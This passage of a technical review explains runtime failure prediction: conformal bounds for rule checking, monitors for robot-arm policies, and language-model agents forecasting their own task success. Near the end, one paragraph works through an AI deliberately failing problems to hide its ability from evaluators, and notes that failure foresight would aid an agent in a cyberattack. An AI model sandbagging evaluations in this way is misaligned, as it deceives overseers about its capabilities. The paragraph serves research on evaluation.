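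*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studies 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance began to close on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement. In every episode, the driver had not touched the controls in the three seconds before it began. The model uses the urgency of the approach and how fast that urgency is changing to estimate the chance of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second, which is far too short for a handover. It is tested on drivers who are not in the training data, so it can't succeed just by learning one driver's habits.

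A predictor of human discomfort can still be useful. Manual disengagements include dangers that the car's own safety system missed, and an experienced test driver's unease is some evidence of danger. The labels also take almost no extra work to collect, since a safety driver has to be in the car anyway. In the Technical University of Munich press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, Kuhn points out that every critical situation on a test drive adds a training example.

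How well this reply works depends on what the car does with the prediction. If the car only needs to decide when a passenger should start watching the road, it is enough to know that a trained driver would soon want control. An emergency stop in a motorway lane needs stronger evidence, because stopping there is dangerous and the test driver may have taken over only out of caution.

### Checking a predicted path against a rule

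A written rule, such as staying in the lane, can be checked without interpreting a driver's motives. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) forecast, while a system runs, whether it will break such a rule, a method called predictive runtime verification. They predict what the machine will probably do under its present controller, whereas a predictive safety filter looks for a safe plan that the machine could follow.

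A neural network first learns from recorded runs to predict the machine's next states from those so far. The monitor then calculates the margin by which the predicted path satisfies the rule. If an aircraft must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds and its lowest predicted altitude is 790 metres, the margin is 40 metres. A negative margin means that the predicted path breaks the rule. (The "STL" in the title is signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements may change over time.)

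The network's predictions contain errors, so a small positive margin is not enough. Conformal prediction calculates how large the margin has to be, using errors from past runs that the network did not train on. Suppose that a car must stay at least five metres behind the vehicle ahead for the next two seconds. On nine past drives, engineers subtract the true margin from the predicted one, so that a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic. In order of size, the errors in metres are

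−0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4, 2.6

The engineers then proceed as follows:

1. They choose *δ*, the highest acceptable probability that the error on a new drive will exceed the allowance. Here *δ* is 20%.
2. With *k* past errors, they calculate the position

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

   where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

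3. They take the error in that position as the allowance *C*. The eighth-smallest error is 1.4 metres.
4. On a new drive, the monitor subtracts *C* from the predicted margin. A predicted margin of 2.0 metres leaves 0.6 metres, so the drive passes. A predicted margin of 1.0 metre leaves −0.4, so the monitor warns.

The calculation works because, if the new drive comes from the same conditions as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are sorted from smallest to largest (ignoring ties). It exceeds the eighth-smallest old error only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This holds regardless of how the network works or the shape of the error distribution. A poor network's allowance is still valid but larger, so the monitor warns more often.

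Greater confidence requires more data. With *δ* at 10%, the allowance in the example rises to 2.6 metres. With *δ* at 5%, the allowance would be the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so the method sets it to infinity and the monitor warns on every drive. A 5% limit needs at least 19 past drives.

The guarantee holds only on average across all drives from the same conditions. For example, the errors could exceed the allowance on half of the drives through busy junctions if they hardly ever did so elsewhere. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a drive that fails the check may turn out to be safe.

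### Tests on a simulated F-16 and a simulated car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 performing a ground collision avoidance manoeuvre. They trained the network on 1,520 flights, calculated the allowance from another 5,680 and tested the monitor on 100 more. At 2.3 seconds into each test flight, the monitor checked whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, with *δ* set to 5%.

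The prediction error stayed within the allowance on 96 of the 100 flights, close to the intended 95%. No flight that passed the check went on to break the rule. That result doesn't show how many warnings were false, because it covers only flights that passed.

One of two neural-network controllers steered the car round a long left-hand bend in the simulator CARLA. One rule required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. Another required that, if it strayed more than 1.25 metres from the centre, it return to within that distance in five seconds or less and stay there for five more. For each controller, the researchers used 700 runs for training, 200 for the allowance and 100 for testing.

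For the four combinations of controller and rule, the error stayed within the allowance on 92 to 98 of the 100 test runs. At most two runs in 100 passed the check and then broke the rule. The same network worked for both rules because it doesn't need the rule to predict the car's path. A predictor trained on disengagements would need new labels if the definition of failure changed.

### Why a longer forecast needs a wider bound

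Lindemann and colleagues also describe a second version, which they call indirect. It puts a bound around the predicted state at each future step and checks the rule against the worst states within those bounds. This helps show when and where the trouble will come, which a single allowance for the whole forecast doesn't. An engineer can see, for example, that the aircraft is at risk of flying too low 1.5 seconds from now.

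The bounds widen with the horizon partly because errors add up along the path, as they do in a robust safety filter. In the F-16 test, the bound was wider at 100 steps than at 50, and wider still at 200.

There is also a statistical reason. The indirect version promises that all of its bounds will hold at once with probability 1 − *δ*. With *H* future steps there are *H* chances for a bound to fail, so each step may use only part of the permitted error:

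$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{\delta}{H}$$

If the nine drives in the earlier example were used to set bounds for two steps, each step would get 10% instead of 20%. The formula would then use the largest error at each step instead of the second largest. Nine drives would be too few for three steps.

The F-16 forecast had 200 steps, so each step's bound was allowed only a 0.025% chance of failing. With 5,680 flights, the formula uses the largest error from any flight as the bound, and with fewer than 3,999 it would give no finite bound. The 200 car runs could have supported bounds for at most ten steps, and the researchers tested only the direct version on the car.

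The direct version makes one comparison for the whole path, so it does not divide *δ*. Its allowance still usually grows with the horizon, because the network's errors grow too. Looking further ahead therefore tends to produce more warnings in either version.

### When conditions differ from the calibration data

The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from different conditions. If rain doubled every error in the nine-drive example, three of the nine errors would exceed the allowance of 1.4 metres. The monitor's guarantee of at most 20% would then be false, and the calculation would not reveal it.

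The conditions behind such a guarantee can be narrow. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version of the F-16 example in which the starting altitude averages 1,000 feet with a standard deviation of 10 feet. A flight that starts at 1,200 feet is 20 standard deviations above the average. The bound might still hold for that flight, but the theorem does not show that it would.

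*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses changed conditions. In a simple case, if the change alters the probability of any outcome by at most 3 percentage points, a 5% limit becomes an 8% limit. To keep the 5% limit, an engineer has to set *δ* to 2%, which requires a wider allowance and at least 49 past runs instead of 19. The engineer also has to know how large the change could be, which is difficult for weather the car has never driven in.

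If all the calibration drives were in clear air, a monitor that uses only speed and lane position would classify a car approaching a fog bank as safe. Including drives through fog would widen the allowance for error on every drive, unless the predictor also receives data on the visibility ahead.

A software update can invalidate the calibration too, because the new version may drive differently. It can also invalidate a predictor trained on disengagements, because that predictor learned the weaknesses of the earlier version.

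### False alarms when failures are rare

Half of the sequences in Kuhn's test ended in a disengagement. On the road the share is much smaller. Suppose that a car disengages once in ten hours. Ten hours contain 3,600 ten-second windows, and only one of them ends in a disengagement. A predictor that catches 90% of disengagements and has a false-alarm rate of 5% will probably catch that one. It will also raise false alarms in

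$$0.05 \times 3{,}599 \approx 180$$

of the other windows, or once every three minutes and 20 seconds. That is 180 false alarms for each disengagement, and 200 for each one that the predictor catches.

Kuhn's combined predictor would do worse at the setting described earlier, where its 15% false-alarm rate would produce about 540 false alarms in ten hours. About 85% of its warnings would be right in a test with equal numbers of failures and successes, but fewer than one in 600 would be right on this drive. A driver might notice fewer separate alarms, because one difficult junction can trigger alarms in several windows in a row. To raise as many true alarms as false ones, a predictor that catches 90% of disengagements would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025%, or one window in 4,000.

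False alarms become a bigger problem as cars fail less often. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists disengagement rates that companies claimed for 2018, from one per hour for Comma AI to one per 11,000 miles for Waymo. At Comma AI's rate, the predictor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 18 false alarms for each disengagement. At Waymo's rate and an average speed of 30 mph, it would raise about 6,600. Its AUROC could be the same in both cars, because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are.

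Selecting risky moments beforehand raises the base rate of failures, but many warnings can still be false. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) examines simulated drives that had ended without a failure. The researchers picked out the most critical encounters with other road users and varied the tests to see which encounters could lead to a failure. A classifier that used distance, relative speed and time to collision found 64% to 86% of the dangerous encounters in all but one scenario, where it found 31%. Only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged were dangerous.

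Rare failures also weaken the guarantee from conformal prediction. A 5% limit on missed violations applies to all runs, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. If one window in 3,600 contains a violation, a monitor that never gave a warning would miss violations in only 0.03% of windows and would meet the limit. Engineers could instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses by calibrating on past failures alone. They would need enough recorded failures, and the false-alarm rate would still have no limit.

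Whether 180 false alarms in ten hours are too many depends on what happens after each alarm. If the car left a longer gap and lost five seconds each time, it would lose 15 minutes in total. If the driver had to take over each time, that would happen 18 times an hour, almost always unnecessarily.

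## Robot arms: warnings before a task fails

A disengagement may reflect real danger or only a test driver's unease. The outcome is clearer with a robot arm, because at the end of an attempt the block is either in the box or not. Researchers can also let a simulated arm fail hundreds of times without risk. But most of their data show only whether an attempt failed, not when it began to go wrong.

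### How small errors compound

Many robot arms learn by imitation. People guide the arm through a task many times, and a neural network called the policy learns which movement to make for each camera image. The demonstrations mostly show the task going well. Suppose the arm grips a block one centimetre off centre, and the block tilts as the arm lifts it. The policy was trained on few images of tilted blocks, so its next movement is less reliable and may tilt the block further, making the next image even less familiar.

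If a policy slips on 1% of its movements, a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) of 50 movements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one slip. Few of these slips would matter if the arm always returned to a familiar position. But if one slip raises the chance of another to 20% per movement, there is an 89% chance of a second slip within the next ten movements. A monitor has to warn between the first slip and the point where the arm can no longer recover.

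Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) observe in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that recent policies often handle one unfamiliar image, but that several in a row are likely to cause errors they can't recover from. Their monitor, FIPER, looks for this pattern together with signs of uncertainty in the policy's choice of actions.

### Unfamiliar scenes and undecided movements

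FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The target network *g* has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary. The predictor network *f* learns to reproduce those outputs, but only for observations from successful rollouts. On a familiar observation *O*, the two networks nearly agree. On an unfamiliar one, *f* has had no chance to learn the arbitrary output of *g*, so the distance between them tends to be larger:

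$$s(O) = \lVert f(O) - g(O) \rVert$$

Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the camera image instead of the raw pixels. The summary leaves out much of what doesn't matter to the policy, so a change in the background is less likely to raise the score. Using the summary also lets *f* learn from as few as ten rollouts.

The second score uses the policy's plans. At each planning step, the policy generates an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, then carries out the first part and plans again. In one task it plans 16 movements and carries out eight. The plans are partly random, so FIPER can draw many from the same image and compare them. For each future movement, it divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts how many plans put the gripper in each. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of plans in cell *c*, the entropy is

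$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The action-chunk entropy is the sum of these values over all movements in the chunk.

Suppose the arm has to pass an obstacle, and 16 of 32 plans put the gripper in one cell on the left and the other 16 put it in one cell on the right. The entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 plans are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy is 3 bits, although the positions may be closer together. Variance could rank the two cases the wrong way round, because a policy that has learned two good routes has a large variance even when everything is going well.

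FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm. When Römer and colleagues used single steps instead, the monitors flagged most successful rollouts. When they added up the scores from the start of the rollout, alarms came much later, because that method detected failed rollouts mainly by their greater length.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure, so this rule lets the policy continue in a new scene as long as its plans agree. However, FIPER can miss a failure in which the plans agree but are wrong.

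### How many failures FIPER caught

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, robots pushed blocks into boxes of matching colours, stacked blocks, and pushed a T-shaped object into position. A real arm folded a rope into a pretzel, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. FIPER learned from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one, and needed no failed ones.

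The tests included blocks of new sizes and chairs in new starting positions. For some rollouts, the researchers twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera image did not show the problem, which appeared only after the arm had laid down one end and the rope sprang back.

The table compares three ways of setting the thresholds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm, so a monitor that always or never raised an alarm would score 0.5. Alarm times are given as a share of the maximum episode length and include only the failures that FIPER caught.

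| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 30% |
| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 47% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 45% |

The first row contains the paper's main result, but the paper's guarantee applies only to the other two rows. Their thresholds come from conformal prediction, which guarantees that at most a chosen share *δ* of new successful rollouts will trigger an alarm at any point, if conditions stay the same. A separate threshold for each moment limits false alarms only at that moment, and a successful rollout has many moments at which it could trigger one. With the guaranteed band, FIPER catches 72% of failures instead of 91%, and the average alarm comes at 47% of the maximum length instead of 30%. Römer and colleagues consider the conformal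 thresholds better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

The guarantee says nothing about missed failures. A limit on those would have required recorded failures, which the researchers had deliberately done without.

Even the limit on false alarms did not hold in the test. The band flagged an average of 16% of successes across limits from 1% to 10%. The researchers attribute this to the rollouts in changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. There were also only ten calibration rollouts. By the formula from the nine-drive example, ten can support a limit no stricter than 1/11, or about 9%.

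Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with 0.66 for sorting blocks and 0.96 for pushing the chair. The three simulated tasks, with 1,500 test rollouts between them, averaged 0.70. The two real tasks raise the overall average to 0.78 but had only 20 test rollouts each. For every method, the researchers picked the window length and threshold type that worked best across these five tasks, so results might well be worse on a new task.

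About half of the simulated rollouts failed, which is far more than anyone would accept from a working arm. If an arm failed in five of 100 attempts, FIPER's most sensitive setting would catch four or five of those failures and raise 33 false alarms. Römer and colleagues suggest this could be acceptable in surgery, where an early warning is valuable. In a warehouse, a misplaced object often does no harm, and a person would have to check every alarm.

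### Learning from failures

Two other monitors learn from failed rollouts as well as successful ones. Both work with vision-language-action models, large policies that follow written instructions. Most of the tests use three of these policies, OpenVLA, π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0</sub>-FAST.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads a robot policy's internal features, the last-layer numbers that the policy turns into movements. When the policy π<sub>0</sub>-FAST was failing, its features gathered in the same region whatever the task. In one run, they entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. A small network converts the features into a failure score at every step. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, and the other is a recurrent network that reads the steps in order. Both are trained on several tasks so that they can also monitor tasks they have never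 seen.

In simulation, the adding version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. The recurrent version scored 0.82 and 0.77. The best competing method on new tasks, which compares the features with stored ones from past successes and failures, scored 0.74. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, because the policy has already computed the features. These AUROC figures use the highest score from the whole rollout, so a detector that recognised every failure only in the last second would still get a perfect 1.

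ReAP, the monitor from Liu and colleagues, consists of a detector and a predictor. The detector estimates the current risk from the camera images. The predictor uses the policy's proposed movements and the detector's internal summary of the scene to calculate what that summary will be after the movements. The detector's final layer converts the predicted summary into a future risk before the arm moves. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. It predicts ten control steps ahead, or one step for OpenVLA, which plans only one movement at a time.

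ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 across four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. With a real two-armed robot, it was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues also ran FIPER on the simulated tasks. FIPER matched or slightly exceeded ReAP's accuracy in three of the four combinations, but its alarms came later. In the fourth, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.78 for ReAP.

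The predictor uses the proposed movements. When the researchers gave it movements from a different rollout of the same task, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67. But the detector reached 0.74 without using any movements, and in the other three combinations the predictor and detector were within 0.01 of each other. Predicting 20 or 30 steps ahead gave slightly worse results than predicting ten. The main benefit of combining the predictor and detector was earlier alarms.

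### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

An alarm at 30% of the maximum episode length may come before or after the failure, so calculating its lead time requires establishing when the failure happened. Suppose a task has a limit of 60 seconds and the alarm comes after 18. If the arm drops the block after 25 seconds, the alarm is seven seconds early. If it drops the block after 12 seconds, the alarm is six seconds late. An alarm can come after the failure because the arm may go on grasping at nothing until time runs out.

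For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 1,500 simulated rollouts frame by frame and marked the failure onset by hand. They defined this as the moment the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery.

Such labels also improve training. SAFE learns from labels for whole rollouts, so if an arm works normally for 200 steps and then drops a pot, all 200 normal steps count as examples of failure. FailureSpot uses the same kind of internal features as SAFE but trains in two stages. It first learns from rough labels that a program calculates from the policy's plans, on the assumption that a failing arm makes inconsistent plans or unusually large movements. It then learns from onsets that people mark in only the 15% of training-task rollouts where the detector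 is least certain.

Ma and colleagues measured how well each detector separated failing moments from normal ones on new tasks. With a simple network, FailureSpot had an AUROC of 0.91 for π<sub>0</sub> and 0.86 for π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for SAFE. For OpenVLA it scored only 0.63, slightly below SAFE's 0.65.

The hand-marked onsets were essential. With the rough labels alone, the AUROC for π<sub>0</sub> was about 0.34, worse than chance, probably because π<sub>0</sub> often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stay consistent while it fails. FIPER could also miss such failures because it relies on disagreement among the policy's plans.

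A detector that matched the onset labels perfectly would raise its alarm at the onset, not before it. By that standard, FailureSpot detects failures rather than predicting them. Its alarms are still useful if the arm can recover; for example, an arm that misses a cup can usually try again. Lead time runs from the alarm until the arm can no longer complete the task. That point may come well after the onset, but the labels don't mark it.

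At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average failure onset, but some alarms could still have come after their own failures began. For example, if two failures begin at steps 200 and 400 and their alarms come at steps 250 and 300, the alarms are 25 steps early on average, but the first is 50 steps late. *SAFE* also relies on average times for its claim that its alarms may come before the failure, so it has the same problem. In the paper's two examples of failures on a real arm, one alarm came after the policy had frozen and the other after the object had slipped from the gripper.

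Liu and colleagues compared each alarm with the onset in the same rollout. They estimated the onsets with a vision-language model, so these are approximate. The table gives their results for three monitors, including the adding version of SAFE. The shares of flagged successes are calculated from their figures.

| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm, as a share of the rollout |
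|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 48.7% after onset |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5.0% after onset |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8.1% before onset |
| π<sub>0</sub> | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after onset |
| π<sub>0</sub> | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after onset |
| π<sub>0</sub> | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before onset |

A failed rollout lasted 535 control steps, so ReAP's average alarm came about 43 steps before the onset for OpenVLA and 24 steps before it for π<sub>0</sub>. If the arm takes 20 steps per second, those warnings came roughly two seconds and one second ahead. A person would often need longer to take over, but many arms can stop instead, which is usually safe in a task like stacking plates.

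ReAP must also have learned to recognise situations that tend to end badly, because it predicts consequences only one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for π<sub>0</sub>, which is too short to explain all of this lead. Its training labels encourage this, since the labelled risk rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed rollout to 1 at the end. When Liu and colleagues instead labelled every step of a failed rollout as 1, the detector's average alarm time on OpenVLA rose from 45% to 95% of the rollout, with each missed failure counted as 100%.

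The comparison puts the other two monitors, FIPER and SAFE, at a slight disadvantage. OpenVLA normally produces one fixed movement for each image, so the researchers had to generate artificial alternatives for FIPER to compare. They also trained SAFE with their own rising labels, which made its alarms on OpenVLA earlier but less accurate.

Early alarms are easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Diff-DAgger, another method in the comparison, gave the earliest alarms for π<sub>0</sub>, on average 12% of the rollout's length before the onset, but it also flagged 93% of the successful rollouts.

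### New tasks and changed conditions

All of these monitors do worse on tasks they weren't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained each one on seven of ten OpenVLA tasks and tested it on the other three. Compared with training on all ten, ReAP's balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.68 and FIPER's from 0.81 to 0.60. Even these scores relied on thresholds set using successful rollouts of the new tasks, which an operator wouldn't have on the first day.

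The variety of training tasks may matter too. In its original test, SAFE trained on seven of the same ten tasks and had an AUROC of 0.73 on the other three for both π<sub>0</sub> and OpenVLA. When Ma and colleagues trained it on only three tasks and tested it on the remaining seven, its AUROC fell to 0.68 for π<sub>0</sub> and to 0.55, little better than chance, for OpenVLA.

A familiar task can also become difficult when its surroundings change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They then added rollouts with extra objects or paraphrased instructions to both its training and calibration data, and called the result SAFECAST. The table gives F1 scores averaged over a wide range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

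| Test | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated π<sub>0</sub> | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulated OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real π<sub>0</sub> | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real π<sub>0</sub>-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added rollouts helped in every test, but on the real arm with π<sub>0</sub>, both detectors scored below a rule that predicts failure every time. That rule would be useless in practice, but it does well on F1 because about 58% of the rollouts failed and F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting success. Even so, SAFE's F1 of 0.41 suggests that it missed many failures, and the added rollouts closed less than half of the gap.

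Real-robot data were scarce. For π<sub>0</sub>, SAFE trained on 44 ordinary rollouts, and SAFECAST added 32 changed ones. A detector trained in simulation, with real rollouts used only to set its thresholds, had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real data. Simulation may therefore be an easy source of failures for training these detectors.

Engineers still have to guess which changes the robot will encounter. Adding many more kinds of change to the simulated data, such as new lighting and table textures, generally gave worse results than adding only extra objects and paraphrases. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change.

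## Asking language-model agents whether they will succeed

A language model can state how likely it is to succeed, whereas a robot arm needs a separate monitor. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they could answer it. For each training question, a model produced 30 answers, and an extra output added to the network was trained to predict the share that were correct. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the predictions were also poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. They did respond sensibly to new information, however. The model predicted an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo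 hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78% chance once the prompt included an encyclopaedia article on the subject.

### Why long tasks are harder to forecast

A model can answer a trivia question in one step, but an agent fixing a fault in a large program may read dozens of files, edit several and run tests. At the start, the agent has seen almost nothing of what will decide the outcome, so it has to forecast its success before it knows whether the information it needs is available.

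Small errors in estimating an agent's reliability also compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right will succeed 61% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will succeed 37% of the time. Misjudging per-step reliability by half a percentage point therefore changes the forecast by 24 points. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened tasks of the same kind in stages. In one set, where the model controls a body in its surroundings, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and finally 7%. Extrapolating from the short tasks would have greatly overestimated success on the long ones.

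Real agents can also undo mistakes, and there may be many routes to a solution, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which deals with training agents to make such forecasts, therefore asks for the probability that the whole attempt will succeed:

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is the confidence the agent states at step *t*, *h*<sub>t</sub> is everything that has happened so far, and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds.

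### Forecasting 1,140 coding tasks in advance

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with short tasks. They showed each model 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench collection and asked for the probability that it would solve each one in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the problem in a separate conversation.

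The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering. Otherwise a model could have solved the problem in its reasoning and then judged its finished answer instead of forecasting whether it would succeed.

Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

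A model can achieve an AUROC above 0.5 by estimating how hard tasks are in general, without any information about its own abilities. For example, a problem with five interacting requirements is harder for anyone than a problem with one. Kadavath and colleagues had already raised the possibility that their models were learning this general difficulty. An operator who only wants to know which tasks to give an agent can use predictions based on either general difficulty or the model's own abilities.

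### How overconfidence leads to losing contracts

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. Each contract was a BigCodeBench problem that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the problem and received the result before the next offer.

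If *p* is the chance of success, accepting a contract earns on average

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1$$

dollars, so an agent that wants to maximize its profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. Take an invented set of ten contracts, four easy and six hard, and an agent that states too high a chance for both kinds:

| | Four easy contracts | Six hard contracts |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 80% | 20% |
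| Stated chance of success | 95% | 55% |
| Average profit per contract, by the stated chance | $0.90 | $0.10 |
| Average profit per contract, by the true chance | $0.60 | −$0.60 |

The agent accepts all ten because each one looks profitable. It expects to earn $4.20 but loses $1.20 on average. If it had stated the true chances, it would have declined the hard contracts and earned $2.40. The agent rates every easy contract above every hard one and follows the correct rule, so the whole loss comes from overconfidence. A higher threshold, such as 75%, would prevent the loss.

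Overconfidence does more harm when the penalty for failure is larger. If an agent earned $1 for success and lost $3 for failure, it should accept a task only when its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that put its chance at 80% when it was really 50% would accept, expecting to gain 20 cents per task, but would lose $1 per task on average.

Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 problems that every model in their original group had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts once. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even, and a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. A run of failures also gave no clue about whether the next contract was solvable. Leaving out the problems that only some models solved probably made the forecasts easier, since borderline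 cases are the hardest to predict.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Accepting half of the offers at random would still have earned nothing, but the model's forecasts already held some information about which problems it could solve, and it began to profit from that information once it stopped accepting nearly everything. For example, if 65% of the contracts it accepted were solvable, it would earn an average of 30 cents per accepted contract, or 15 cents per offer.

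None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence. At the ninth contract, they all still predicted success on more than half of the problems, even though the instructions described past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence. However, a model could only learn from contracts it had accepted, because it never found out whether it would have succeeded on the ones it declined.

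A stated probability is of little use if it is unrelated to what the agent does, so Barkan and colleagues checked the models' decisions against their forecasts. For each level of earnings, they found the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Using these probabilities as thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions. The models were also risk-averse, which helps explain why Sonnet 3.5 declined so many more contracts after only a small fall in its stated confidence. If most forecasts lie just above the threshold, a small fall pushes many of them below it.

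Better forecasting would also have drawbacks. Barkan and colleagues point out that failed actions can expose an agent carrying out a cyberattack, so an agent that foresaw its failures would be more useful to an attacker. Overconfidence would also make it harder for an AI to hide its ability by aiming for a particular low score. Suppose it expects to solve 80 of 100 problems but can solve only 60, all of them among the 80. To score 50, it deliberately fails 30 of the 80, chosen at random. It then scores about 38, and evaluators might notice the shortfall.

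### Forecasts after every tool call

The third experiment used longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which an agent has to fix a reported issue in an existing software project. Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on 499 of the problems, allowing up to 70 tool calls (such as commands to read a file or run a program) per problem. After every call, they asked the agent for the probability that it would resolve the issue with its remaining calls. They asked once more after it submitted its work.

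Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, contrary to the researchers' expectations. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than models that didn't.

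The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated these tasks from the rest, and then climbed slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, if an agent is 90% confident early in a task it will solve but only 60% confident in one it will fail, the gap is a useful warning. If the second figure later rises to 88%, the gap is too small to give much warning.

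The later figures also include tasks that had already ended. When an agent submitted its work before the 70th call, the researchers carried its last forecast forward to the remaining steps. An AUROC at step 60 may therefore include a task that ended at step 20, even though a warning at step 60 would have come too late to use.

### A second agent as forecaster

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent make the forecasts, using the same model as the agent that did the work but in a separate session. The tasks were 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files.

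Before the work began, the forecasting agent could read the task and the project's files but could not run or change any code. During the work, it read the record of the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes). In another version of this review, it was told to look for bugs before giving a probability. The table compares the average forecasts with the true success rates.

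| Model | True success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

All but one of the average forecasts were too high. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others.

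The forecasts were not much better at ranking the tasks. The next table gives their AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper states them.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
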